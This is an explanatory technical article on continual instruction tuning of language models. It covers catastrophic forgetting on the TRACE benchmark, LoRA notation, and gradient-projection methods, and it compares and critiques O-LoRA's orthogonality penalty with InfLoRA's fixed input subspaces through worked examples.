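# Orthogonal low-rank adapters for continual instruction tuning of language models

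## Sequential fine-tuning, forgetting and low-rank adapters

Continual instruction tuning means fine-tuning a language model on one task after another, starting each round from the model the previous round produced. The model tends to lose what it learned in earlier rounds. To counter this, orthogonal low-rank adapter methods give each task its own small trainable update and keep that update at right angles to the directions that earlier tasks use, so that new training disturbs old behavior as little as possible.

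The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) divides the training of a large language model into pre-training on a very large body of text, fine-tuning on instruction data, and alignment, which aims to reduce harmful or biased behavior. In instruction tuning, which belongs to the second stage, developers train the model on written instructions paired with correct answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), who introduced O-LoRA in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, gave every example the same four parts: a task definition, the permitted answers, the input text and the expected answer. Because the task is described in words, one model can perform many tasks and attempt some that it was never trained on.

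Continual learning is the study of training on tasks that arrive in sequence. Most work on orthogonal adapters adopts its strict form, which has two restrictions. While training on task t, the developer has only that task's data, because earlier data is private, deleted or too costly to keep. In use, the model must answer without a label identifying the task. *CoDe-LoRA* (Liu, Fang and He, 2026) still adopts both restrictions.

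### One model, eight tasks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, provide a concrete case. They took Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and trained it on eight tasks in a fixed order, with 5,000 examples for each. The model first learned to judge the stance of Chinese social media posts (C-STANCE), then to classify financial-policy texts as hawkish or dovish (FOMC), then to summarize city council meetings (MeetingBank). After that came Python code completion, school science questions, two sets of arithmetic problems and the simplification of German news articles. In one version of the experiment they trained a single small adapter throughout and replayed no old data. The scores after the first three rounds were:

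| After training on | C-STANCE | FOMC | MeetingBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | 0.511 | – | – |
| FOMC | 0.450 | 0.713 | – |
| MeetingBank | 0.412 | 0.550 | 0.510 |

Scores in the first two columns fall from top to bottom, and later rounds were much worse. By the end of round eight, FOMC was at 0.240, code completion at 0.004, and the science questions and both arithmetic sets at exactly zero. This collapse is usually called catastrophic forgetting, and it is easy to reproduce on a small scale. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) taught a model of two million parameters to add, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1000, in that order, and each new skill wiped out the ones before. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports forgetting in larger models too, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

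In the Llama run, the FOMC score fell to zero after the science questions in round five, then rose to 0.421 after round six, which trained on arithmetic and contained no FOMC data. Arithmetic training is very unlikely to have retaught the model about monetary policy. Guessing would score above zero on a task with a handful of labels, so the model had probably started to answer in the wrong form after round five. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that a sudden drop in score need not mean that training has erased the underlying knowledge.

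Interference is a change in the model's outputs on an earlier task's inputs caused by training on a new task. It can lead to forgetting, which is a loss of performance on the earlier task, but it can also be harmless or even useful. Orthogonal methods aim to reduce interference, while benchmarks measure forgetting.

The standard scores come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Write R(i, j) for the score on task j after training on task i, and T for the number of tasks. Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

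ACC = (1/T) Σⱼ R(T, j)

For the table above it is (0.412 + 0.550 + 0.510)/3 = 0.491. Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final score with its score just after its own round:

BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} [R(T, j) − R(j, j)]

Here that gives (−0.099 − 0.163)/2 = −0.131, and the negative sign means forgetting. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps on a task that the model has not yet trained on:

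FWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j>1} [R(j−1, j) − b(j)]

The baseline b(j) is the score on task j before round one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used a randomly initialized network for this, but for a language model the pre-trained model is a more informative baseline. Computing forward transfer requires the cells above the diagonal, which are empty in the TRACE tables. If the pre-trained model had scored 0.45 on FOMC, and 0.50 after training on C-STANCE alone, FOMC would contribute +0.05.

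Over all eight tasks, the Llama run ended with an average "accuracy" of 0.127 and a backward transfer of −0.457. The average combines different metrics, since MeetingBank's score measures word overlap with a reference summary and the code and German tasks use their own similarity scores. The formula for backward transfer that Wang and colleagues give in *TRACE* divides by T, which would produce about −0.40, but their reported figure matches division by T−1. Comparisons of backward transfer across papers therefore need to use the same divisor.

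### Low-rank adapters and their notation

A transformer, the network design behind current language models, consists largely of linear layers. Each multiplies an input vector h, of length d_in, by a weight matrix W of shape d_out × d_in. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, freeze W and train a separate update:

ΔW = BA, with A of shape r × d_in and B of shape d_out × r

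The layer's output becomes Wh + BAh. The input matrix A takes the dot product of h with each of its r rows, and the output matrix B turns the resulting r numbers into a change in the output. A therefore determines which input directions affect the adapter, and B determines which output directions the adapter can change. The rank r is the number of directions the adapter can use in that layer. Hu and colleagues initialize A randomly and B to zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, a developer can add BA to W and run the model at its original speed. To switch tasks, the developer can subtract BA and add another task's adapter.

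With d_in = d_out = 4096, W has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 entries. An adapter of rank 8 has r(d_in + d_out) = 8 × 8192 = 65,536 entries, or 1/256 as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same sizes in its example. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only two kinds of attention matrix at rank 4.

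Later papers do not agree on the letters. The O-LoRA paper writes the update as AB, and so do Liang and Li (2024), in *InfLoRA*, a method that chooses the input matrix before training starts. The convention here is the original one, with A always on the input side:

| Work | Update as printed | Its letter for the input matrix A | Its letter for the output matrix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | BA | A | B |
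| O-LoRA | AB | B | A |
| InfLoRA | AB | B | A |
| CoDe-LoRA | BA | A | B |

Carelessly translating O-LoRA's notation can turn its orthogonality condition into a different constraint. The O-LoRA paper writes the condition between an earlier task i and the current task t as AᵢᵀAₜ = 0, where A is the left factor. In the convention above, this becomes BᵢᵀBₜ = 0, which concerns outputs. Liu and colleagues instead present O-LoRA's condition as AᵢAₜᵀ = 0, with A as the right factor, which concerns inputs.

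The evidence is mixed on whether low rank alone prevents forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that, after instruction tuning on code, a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 on tests of its earlier abilities, compared with 0.509 for one trained with a rank-64 adapter. With mathematics data, however, a rank-256 adapter forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirms that LoRA forgets less when the models fit the new task equally well, but LoRA forgot more in some of the paper's runs with high learning rates. In Marek and colleagues' test on a 205-million-parameter model, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

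Those experiments concern knowledge from pre-training. The TRACE results look even worse for LoRA on earlier tasks in a sequence. Llama-2-7B-Chat ended at an average of 0.487 with full fine-tuning and 0.127 with the reused adapter. The adapter runs also used a learning rate ten times higher and made more passes over the data on five of the eight tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA. Still, there is reason not to expect low rank alone to prevent forgetting, because rank limits how many directions an update can use in a layer but not which ones. An update confined to eight directions can still change those that an earlier task depends on.

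Developers can also reduce forgetting with replay, weight penalties or separate adapters for each task. Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into later training and works well where the data exists. It brought Llama-2-7B-Chat to an average of 0.555 on TRACE, with slightly positive backward transfer. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using replay, with both original and model-generated examples, to preserve instruction following in a recent open model. Marek and colleagues found that samples from the model itself can replace stored data. Weight penalties, of which elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best known, add a term to the training loss that grows as weights important to earlier tasks change. Separate adapters avoid interference altogether, but someone or something must pick the right adapter for each input, and nothing learned on one task carries over to the others.

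### How an update can leave old inputs alone

The idea behind orthogonal methods follows from the gradient of a single linear layer. Let e = Wh be the layer's output and L the training loss. Backpropagation delivers an error vector δ = ∂L/∂e, which describes how the loss responds to each output. The weight in row i and column j affects only output i, and does so in proportion to input hⱼ. Its gradient is therefore δᵢhⱼ, and for the whole matrix:

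∂L/∂W = δhᵀ

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of the input. Plain gradient descent adds up such terms over all the examples k of the new task, with step size η:

ΔW = −η Σₖ δₖhₖᵀ

The rows of the total update thus lie in the span of the new task's inputs, meaning the set of all their combinations. Now feed the layer an input h_old from an earlier task. Its output changes by

ΔW h_old = −η Σₖ δₖ(hₖ · h_old)

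Interference in this layer is a sum of the new task's errors, each weighted by the dot product of a new input and the old one. If every dot product is zero, then ΔW h_old = 0 and the layer's output for the old input does not change.

Inputs from real tasks overlap, so projection is needed to keep an update from changing the outputs on old inputs. If the columns of M are perpendicular unit vectors that span the old inputs, replacing ΔW with ΔW(I − MMᵀ) removes the part of each row that lies in that span, and the change on every old input becomes zero. Projection also slows learning. For example, suppose the old input is h_old = (1, 0) and the new input is h_new = (0.6, 0.8). An unprojected update with the row (0.6, 0.8) changes the output by 1.0 on the new input and by 0.6 on the old one. After projection the row is (0, 0.8), and the changes are 0.64 and 0. If the new input lies wholly inside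 the old span, the projected update cannot change its output.

A LoRA adapter leaves the output on an old input h_old unchanged exactly when BAh_old = 0. This holds for any B if every row of the input matrix A is orthogonal to the old inputs, so that Ah_old = 0. If only the output matrices are orthogonal across tasks, the new adapter changes the output in different directions from earlier adapters, but it still changes the output on old inputs.

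The argument extends through a deep network one layer at a time. If the first layer's output on an old example stays the same, the second layer receives the same input, and so on through the last layer. This requires the condition to hold in every trained layer, and it covers only inputs inside the stored span. It doesn't cover parameters trained outside the scheme. *A Deafening Silence* locates much of the forgetting in the output embeddings of words that the new data rarely contains, and reports a 23-fold rise in forgetting when LoRA training also unfroze the output layer. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, can also tilt a projected gradient back toward the protected directions because it rescales each coordinate separately.

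### From stored gradients to stored subspaces

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, applied the projection to all of a network's parameters at once. After each task, they computed the gradient of the network's output for the correct class, which is the direction in parameter space along which that output changes fastest, for each example in a sample from the task. They used output gradients because the loss gradient shrinks toward zero on examples the network already fits well, and so carries little information about what to protect. They made the stored gradients mutually perpendicular and, during the next task, subtracted from each new gradient its components along them. A small enough descent step with the resulting gradient does not increase the new task's loss.

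With 200 stored gradients per task, the method kept 79.5% accuracy on the first of five versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Unprotected training kept 60.6%, and joint training on all the data reached 93.2%. The protection holds only near the parameters reached at the end of the old task, because the stored gradients were computed there and become less accurate as the parameters move. Large learning rates therefore hurt the method. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) later proved that the method resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization in which a network's gradients stay nearly constant during training, though practical networks can leave that regime.

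The obstacle for language models is their size. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that storing N gradients of d parameters takes memory proportional to N × d, and that every training step needs a proportional number of multiplications. One gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing 200 gradients per task takes 2.8 terabytes per task.

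Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, used much less memory by storing input directions, which the formula δhᵀ permits. After each task, they passed a sample of its data through the network and collected the inputs to each layer in a matrix. They then used a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the data they account for, to keep just enough directions to cover a chosen share, such as 95% or 99%. During later tasks, they removed the part of every gradient that lay along the stored directions. After each new task, they added only directions not already in memory. For a layer with 4096 inputs, the memory holds at most 4096 directions of 4096 numbers each, the size of a square weight matrix, however many tasks arrive. On ten shuffled-digit tasks, the method used about 400 times less memory than orthogonal gradient descent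 and reached 93.9% average accuracy, compared with 82.6%.

The memory has a fixed maximum size, and Saha and colleagues point out that filling it leaves no room for new learning. After five dissimilar image datasets, the stored directions already took up 78% of the gradient space. Lowering the coverage threshold frees some directions but allows more interference with earlier tasks. Their networks were small image classifiers, trained with plain gradient descent and updated in all their weights.

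Low-rank adapters gave developers new options for what to store and constrain. In the O-LoRA paper, Wang and colleagues proposed that earlier adapters can replace the old gradients, and penalized overlap between those adapters and the new one. Liang and Li stored input directions and used them to fix each new adapter's input matrix before training.

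## Penalizing overlap with earlier adapters: O-LoRA

Orthogonal gradient descent needs stored gradients from every old task, which take terabytes for a seven-billion-parameter model. O-LoRA, short for orthogonal low-rank adaptation, uses the old adapters instead. Fine-tuning changes a large model mostly within a low-rank subspace, so Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the adapter trained on a task captures the subspace in which that task's gradients lie. If they are right, keeping each new adapter at right angles to the old ones gives much the same protection as orthogonal gradient descent, without storing gradients or old examples.

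### Training on one task after another

The developer first puts every example into the four-part instruction format. The task definitions are short, and all the sentiment datasets, whether of film or product reviews, use the same one, which is to choose the sentiment of the following paragraph from the options. The prompt therefore identifies the kind of task but not the dataset.

At the start of task t, the developer adds a new adapter, with factors Aₜ and Bₜ, to each weight matrix chosen for adaptation. The original weights and the earlier adapters stay frozen, but the earlier adapters remain active. For an input h, the layer computes

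Wh + Σ_{i<t} BᵢAᵢh + BₜAₜh

and training changes only Aₜ and Bₜ. In the form that Wang and colleagues print, translated into the notation used here, the loss to minimize is

Loss = −Σ log p(y | x) + λ₁ Σ_{i<t} ‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖²

The first term is the ordinary training loss, the negative log-probability of the correct answers y given the prompts x. In the second term, BᵢᵀBₜ is an r × r matrix of the dot products between each column of an old output matrix and each column of the new one. The penalty adds up the squares of these dot products, so it is zero exactly when the old and new columns are orthogonal. λ₁ sets the weight of the penalty.

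The formula in the paper has a plus sign before the log-likelihood as well. Maximizing that sum would reward overlap, and minimizing it would make correct answers less likely, so the log-likelihood clearly needs a minus sign.

After training on a task, the developer freezes the new adapter and moves on to the next task. The developer can merge the adapters into the model at any point by replacing W with W + Σ BᵢAᵢ. Users don't have to choose an adapter or supply a task label at inference, but the developer still has to know during training where one task ends and the next begins.

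The old factors are still needed after merging, because the next task's penalty depends on them. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026) describes a variant that merges each adapter right after its task and keeps frozen copies of the old input matrices for the penalty. The O-LoRA reimplementation in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) follows the layout of the original code, with one large concatenated pair of factors for all finished tasks and a second pair that learns the current one.

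The copies are small. At rank 8 and width 4096, one factor has 32,768 entries. If a developer adapts two matrices in each of 32 layers, the copies for one task come to about 2.1 million numbers, or 4 megabytes at two bytes each. Every training step must also compute dot products with all the earlier adapters, so Wang and colleagues slightly overstate when they write that the method adds no training overhead. This extra computation grows with the number of tasks but remains tiny compared with running the model.

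### One step of the penalty

Take adapters of rank 1, so that each output matrix is a single column. Let the old column be b₁ = (1, 0), the new one b₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and λ₁ = 0.5. The dot product is 0.6, so the penalty is 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18. Its gradient with respect to b₂ is

2λ₁(b₁ · b₂)b₁ = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0)

This gradient points along b₁, so a descent step reduces only the overlapping part of b₂. With a step size of 0.1, b₂ becomes (0.54, 0.8). The penalty falls to about 0.146, and the angle between the two columns grows from 53 to 56 degrees.

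Each further step multiplies the first coordinate, x, by 0.9, so x approaches zero without reaching it. In real training the task loss also affects x. Suppose its gradient with respect to x is a constant −0.3, which pushes x up. The two gradients cancel when 2λ₁x = 0.3, so the overlap settles at x = 0.3 for λ₁ = 0.5 and at 0.03 for λ₁ = 5. Some overlap therefore remains wherever it helps the new task.

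*Bilinear Optimization Divergence* (2026) describes O-LoRA as encouraging orthogonality only softly. To measure the remaining overlap, Liu and colleagues trained rank-10 adapters on a short sequence of classification tasks and computed the share of each update's squared size that lay in the input subspace of earlier adapters. The share was 5.05–5.63% without the penalty and 0.47–0.64% with λ₁ = 0.5.

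The penalty can also fall without b₂ rotating. Halving b₂ to (0.3, 0.4) cuts the penalty to 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045, a quarter of its original value, while the angle stays at 53 degrees. If nothing else changes, this also halves the new adapter's effect, so the adapter interferes less with old tasks but contributes less to the new one.

A larger A₂ can even cancel the shrinkage of B₂. Doubling A₂ while halving B₂ leaves the product B₂A₂ unchanged, so the model behaves identically at a quarter of the penalty. In principle, training could bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero this way without changing the update, so a low penalty is weak evidence that two updates are separate.

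This gap can be closed. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) proves that if the rows of A are linearly independent, one can replace them with perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace and adjust B to keep BA exactly the same. If all input matrices were kept in this form, a penalty on them would depend only on angles. Cao and Wu (2025), in *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning*, instead apply their penalty to whole updates, so scaling one factor up and the other down to match has no effect. However, their formula adds a matrix of ones to each update, so the penalty is not generally zero for orthogonal updates.

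### Inputs or outputs

The printed condition constrains the output matrices, and Cao and Wu restate it that way. Most other restatements apply it to the input matrices. Like Liu and colleagues, *Latent-LoRA* (2026) describes O-LoRA as constraining the input matrices and leaving the output matrices free. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) also puts the penalty on the input matrices in its adaptation of the method.

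The released code very probably penalizes the inputs too. The reimplementation in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* follows that code in several details, and its penalty acts on the input-side factors. The discrepancy likely comes from the naming problem described earlier, since "A" is the output-side factor in the paper's formula but the input-side factor in standard LoRA software. If the released code does penalize the inputs, the published results come from a loss containing ‖AᵢAₜᵀ‖² in place of ‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖².

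*Latent-LoRA* mixes up the letters, defining the update as BA but the penalty as the norm of AᵢᵀAⱼ, which compares the wrong dimensions. If the rows of Aᵢ are linearly independent, that product can be zero only when Aⱼ is zero, so enforcing the constraint exactly would prevent the new adapter from learning anything.

The choice of side affects training from the first step. An output-side penalty and its gradient, 2λ₁BᵢBᵢᵀBₜ, start at zero because Bₜ does, so the penalty has no effect until the task loss has moved Bₜ. An input-side penalty acts immediately on the random rows of Aₜ, although random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are already close to perpendicular.

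The side also determines what an old adapter can preserve of the old gradients. Let G be the gradient for the full weight matrix, the sum of the terms δhᵀ derived earlier. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* gives the gradients of the two factors as

∂L/∂B = GAᵀ and ∂L/∂A = BᵀG

Substituting δhᵀ for G turns these into sums of δ(Ah)ᵀ and (Bᵀδ)hᵀ, so training adds combinations of error vectors to the columns of B and combinations of inputs to the rows of A. Since B starts at zero, plain gradient descent builds its columns entirely from the task's error vectors, while the rows of A also contain their random starting values. The B matrix of an earlier adapter therefore captures some of its task's error directions fairly cleanly, with more noise in the input directions captured by A.

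Now consider how training on a new task changes the loss on an old example with input h_old and error vector δ_old. For a small update to this layer, the change is approximately

δ_oldᵀ BₜAₜ h_old

If δ_old lies in the span of an old adapter's output columns, this expression is zero when the new adapter's output columns are orthogonal to the old ones. The layer's output on the old example still changes, but the old loss does not change to first order. Orthogonal gradient descent offers similar protection, and in both cases the protection weakens as the update grows.

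Orthogonal input rows can give a stronger result. If the new adapter's input rows are orthogonal to an old adapter's, and h_old lies in the span of the old rows, then Aₜh_old = 0 and the update does not change the layer's output for h_old, however large it is. This condition rarely holds, because a handful of partly random rows cannot span the inputs from a whole dataset. For example, suppose the old adapter's only row is (1, 0, 0), the new adapter's only row is (0, 1, 0), and the old input is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The two rows are orthogonal, but the product of the new row and the old input is 0.8.

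Orthogonal inputs also fail to keep the outputs of two adapters apart. *Latent-LoRA* measures this kind of interference with the dot product of what adapters i and j add for the same input:

hᵀAᵢᵀBᵢᵀBⱼAⱼh

When BᵢᵀBⱼ = 0, the expression is zero for every h. When only the input directions are orthogonal, it can be nonzero. For example, if the adapters' rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and they share the same output column, both add the same vector for the input (1, 1). So neither version of O-LoRA guarantees that old behavior stays fixed. The output version depends on the old adapters capturing the important error directions, while the input version depends on them capturing the old inputs. Both also depend on the soft penalty removing most of the overlap.

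### Settings

Wang and colleagues ran most experiments on T5, a family of Google language models that read a text with one half of the network and write the answer with the other. They also used LLaMA-7B, an early model from Meta. According to their method section, they put adapters on the query and value matrices, two of the weight matrices in each attention layer, but a later passage names the key and value matrices. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, which reimplements the method, also gives query and value as the original choice.

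All T5 runs used one pass over the data, a constant learning rate of 0.001, batches of 64 examples, 10% dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and no weight decay. The list of settings omits the optimizer and the rank. For the three short sequences of four tasks each, λ₁ was always 0.5 and a second coefficient, λ₂, was always zero.

This second coefficient appears only in the appendix, without a definition. It probably weights a penalty on the size of the new factors, since *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* mentions such a term as an option in the original code. In the sequences of 15 tasks, both coefficients vary by task and by order. The following are some of the values for two of those orders:

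| Task | λ₁, order 4 | λ₁, order 6 | λ₂, order 4 | λ₂, order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| CB (the same question, on a small dataset) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| WiC (does a word keep its meaning across two sentences?) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| IMDB (film review sentiment) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| DBpedia (topic of a Wikipedia text) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
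| Yahoo (topic of a question and answer) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The values of λ₁ used across the two orders differ by up to a factor of 250, and the appendix gives no rule for choosing them. This is awkward because the method is meant for tasks that arrive once and in an unknown order, so a developer cannot rerun the sequence to find better coefficients. Choosing them by scores on earlier tasks would also require keeping some of the earlier data.

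A nonzero λ₂ also complicates the interpretation. If it penalizes the size of both factors, it discourages shrinking one while enlarging the other, but it also favors smaller updates, which tend to cause less forgetting whatever their direction. The results on long sequences therefore reflect both orthogonality and smaller updates. The short sequences use λ₂ = 0, so they are a cleaner test of orthogonality.

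The effect of a given λ₁ depends on the implementation. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* divides the sum of squared overlaps by the number of layers and earlier tasks, so its penalty does not automatically grow as tasks accumulate, unlike the penalty in the O-LoRA paper. Code that sums absolute values instead of squares would also behave differently, because its gradient would keep the same magnitude however small the overlap became, while the gradient of a square shrinks with the overlap.

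Splitting a batch can also change the penalty's strength. When a batch doesn't fit in memory, developers often split it into parts, divide each part's loss by the number of parts and add up the gradients. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, like the original code, doesn't divide the penalties. If a program adds the undivided penalty on each of four parts, the penalty counts four times, and a λ₁ of 0.5 acts like 2.

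The penalty's effect also depends on the number of training steps. For the long sequences, Wang and colleagues report selecting 1,000 training examples per task. If so, one pass in batches of 64 takes only 16 steps. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.001, λ₁ = 0.5 and an old direction of length one, each step would multiply the overlap by 0.999, so the penalty alone would remove less than 2% of it. At λ₁ = 5 it would remove about 15%. An optimizer that rescales its steps can reduce the overlap much faster, and the drop that Liu and colleagues measured suggests that practical runs do remove more. Still, a value of λ₁ is hard to interpret without knowing the optimizer and the length of training.

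The *O-LoRA* code repository by Wang, Chen and colleagues is most helpful for repeating the short-sequence experiments, with scripts for orders 1 to 3 on T5-large and Llama 2.

### Tests of rank and interference

To find out how many directions each adapter needs, Wang and colleagues trained T5-base, a smaller member of the T5 family, at four ranks. Each sequence contained the same four text classification tasks in a different order, and the scores are average accuracies in percent after the last task:

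| Task order | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 74.2 | 73.0 | 75.6 | 74.5 |
| Order 2 | 71.1 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 |
| Order 3 | 73.6 | 74.1 | 71.9 | 74.8 |
| Average | 73.0 | 73.3 | 73.1 | 74.2 |

Raising the rank from 2 to 16 multiplies the number of trainable parameters by eight and improves the score by 1.2 points. Changing the order of the tasks made a larger difference, moving the score by up to 3.9 points at rank 8. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient space has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a few directions account for most of what matters. The result fits that view, but it mainly shows that two directions per matrix are nearly enough for these four tasks. News topics and review sentiment are probably easy for a pre-trained model to learn, and the same adapter size might not be enough for arithmetic or code.

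The test also left most of the available space unused. T5-base has a width of 768, so four rank-16 adapters occupy at most 64 of 768 directions in a matrix. Fully orthogonal adapters of that rank would use up the space after 48 tasks. Wang and colleagues list sequences of hundreds of tasks as an open problem.

To test interference more directly, they then trained on a new task with λ₁ = 0.5 and with λ₁ = 0, and recorded how much the prediction loss changed on samples from previous tasks. It changed less with the penalty. The runs without the penalty also added new adapters and kept the old ones frozen, so the comparison isolates the penalty's effect.

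In another test, on T5-base, they compared the model's hidden states, the vectors passed from layer to layer, on old samples before and after training on a new task. The penalty made the changes smaller in both halves of the network. The hidden states changed more in higher layers than in lower ones, which Wang and colleagues attribute to lower layers holding general knowledge and higher layers holding task-specific knowledge. A simpler contributing factor is that any change in a low layer alters the inputs to all the layers above it, so changes can build up.

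These two tests are good evidence that the penalty reduces interference, but weaker evidence for the hypothesis about gradients, because neither compares the directions in an old adapter with gradients computed on the old task's data. A penalty that only made the new adapter smaller could produce the same results. Comparing runs with equally large updates would help distinguish between these explanations.

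The penalty also does not help in every setting. On the four-task sequences with T5-large, it raised average accuracy from 66.4 to 75.8 compared with adding new adapters alone. O'Neill and colleagues made a similar comparison by teaching Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, twenty invented facts, such as the melting behavior of a fictional metal, one at a time. Each fact got a new rank-16 adapter on the query and value matrices, and all earlier adapters stayed frozen and active. After the last fact, they asked the model questions that required applying the first nineteen or combining them with other knowledge.

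Over three matched runs, the penalty reduced the average overlap between input subspaces from 0.00760 to 0.00288, on a scale where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical. Accuracy was 44.4% without the penalty and 46.7% with it, but O'Neill and colleagues do not consider this difference enough to establish an improvement. A lot of preventable forgetting remained. In a separate experiment, training the later facts on varied examples instead of repeated statements raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points.

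The overlap was tiny even before the penalty. Qwen3-4B has a width of 2,560, so on a scale that averages squared cosines, two random 16-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 16/2,560 = 0.00625 on average. If O'Neill and colleagues used such a scale, their unpenalized adapters overlapped almost as little as random subspaces would, so the penalty could remove little. The new adapters could still respond to the inputs used to teach earlier facts, because most of their content lies outside the few directions that the old adapters recorded.

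## Fixing the subspace before training: InfLoRA

O-LoRA compares each new adapter with the old ones, whose few, partly random rows are a poor record of the inputs that a layer received on earlier tasks. InfLoRA (interference-free low-rank adaptation) records the inputs themselves. Before training each adapter, Liang and Li choose its input matrix A so that it gives zero on the recorded inputs, and then freeze it. Training changes only the output matrix B, and the adapter's output on those inputs stays zero whatever B is, so the method doesn't need O-LoRA's penalty or its weight λ₁.

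### Choosing the input matrix

Suppose the model has finished tasks 1 to t−1. For each layer with an adapter, the developer holds a matrix M. Its columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span most of what the layer received as input on those tasks. Task t then takes five steps:

1. Run the new task's examples through the current model and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix H.
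2. Remove the part of each input that lies in the old subspace: Ĥ = H − MMᵀH.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of Ĥ and use its r strongest input directions as the rows of Aₜ.
4. Set Bₜ to zero, keep Aₜ and W frozen, and train Bₜ.
5. Add BₜAₜ to W and update M with the new task's inputs.

For example, let the memory hold the single direction (1, 0, 0), and let the new task's inputs be (3, 2, 0), (3, −2, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Step 2 leaves (0, 2, 0), (0, −2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The second coordinate has a total squared size of 8 and the third has 1, so with r = 1 the method chooses Aₜ = (0, 1, 0). The new adapter responds differently to the first two inputs but gives zero on the third. It cannot use the first coordinate, which makes up 27 of the inputs' original squared size of 36, because the old task used it. The adapter therefore works with 8/36, or 22%, of that original squared size.

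The rows of Aₜ lie in the complement of the old subspace, meaning all directions orthogonal to it. Liang and Li say the rows also lie in the span of the new inputs, but this is not always true. If the old direction is (1, 0) and the only new input is (0.6, 0.8), step 2 leaves (0, 0.8), which is not a multiple of the new input. The intersection of the two spaces contains only zero here, so an adapter restricted to it could learn nothing. The procedure works because it projects the new inputs onto the complement instead of intersecting the two spaces.

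On the first task the memory is empty, so Ĥ = H and InfLoRA does not protect the abilities the model already had. After step 5 the developer can discard the adapter's factors, since later tasks need only M. As with O-LoRA, users do not supply a task label.

### Why this equals fine-tuning W in a subspace

Liang and Li prove that training B alone has the same effect as fine-tuning W inside the subspace spanned by the rows of A. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. An ordinary descent step with step size η changes W by −ηG. The gradient with respect to B is GAᵀ, so a step on B gives ΔB = −ηGAᵀ, and the layer's total weight changes by

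ΔB A = −ηG AᵀA

The rows of A are perpendicular unit vectors, so AAᵀ is the identity matrix and (AᵀA)(AᵀA) = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)A = AᵀA. Since AᵀA is symmetric and equals its own square, it is a projection onto the span of A's rows. A step on B therefore changes the weights in the same way as a step on W with every row of the step projected onto the chosen subspace. Because B starts at zero, training B and training W with projected steps begin with the same weights. If the weights agree before a step, the gradients agree too, so the weights agree after the step and, by induction, throughout training.

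The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but Liang and Li trained with Adam, whose rescaling breaks the exact match with projected fine-tuning of W. Earlier tasks are still protected because every update has the form ΔB A, which keeps its rows in the span of A. Projecting the gradients of W does not guarantee this under Adam, because the rescaling can move the update out of the subspace.

By construction AₜM = 0, so the new adapter adds nothing to the layer's output for any old input in the span of M. Old adapters still affect the layer's output for new inputs, but this does little harm because Bₜ is trained with them in place and can compensate.

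### Orthogonal adapters and orthogonal inputs

A two-dimensional example shows how InfLoRA differs from the input-side form of O-LoRA, which Liu and colleagues write as AᵢAₜᵀ = 0. Suppose the old task's input is h = (1, 1), its adapter's input matrix is A₁ = (1, 0), and the new adapter's input matrix is A₂ = (0, 1). The two adapters are orthogonal, so the O-LoRA penalty is zero. But A₂h = 1, so the new adapter changes the layer's output on the old input by the column B₂.

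If A₂ = (1, −1)/√2 instead, then A₂h = 0 and the output doesn't change, whatever B₂ is. But this A₂ is not orthogonal to A₁. Their dot product is 0.71, so with λ₁ = 0.5 the penalty would be 0.25. O-LoRA would therefore penalize this harmless adapter but not the harmful one.

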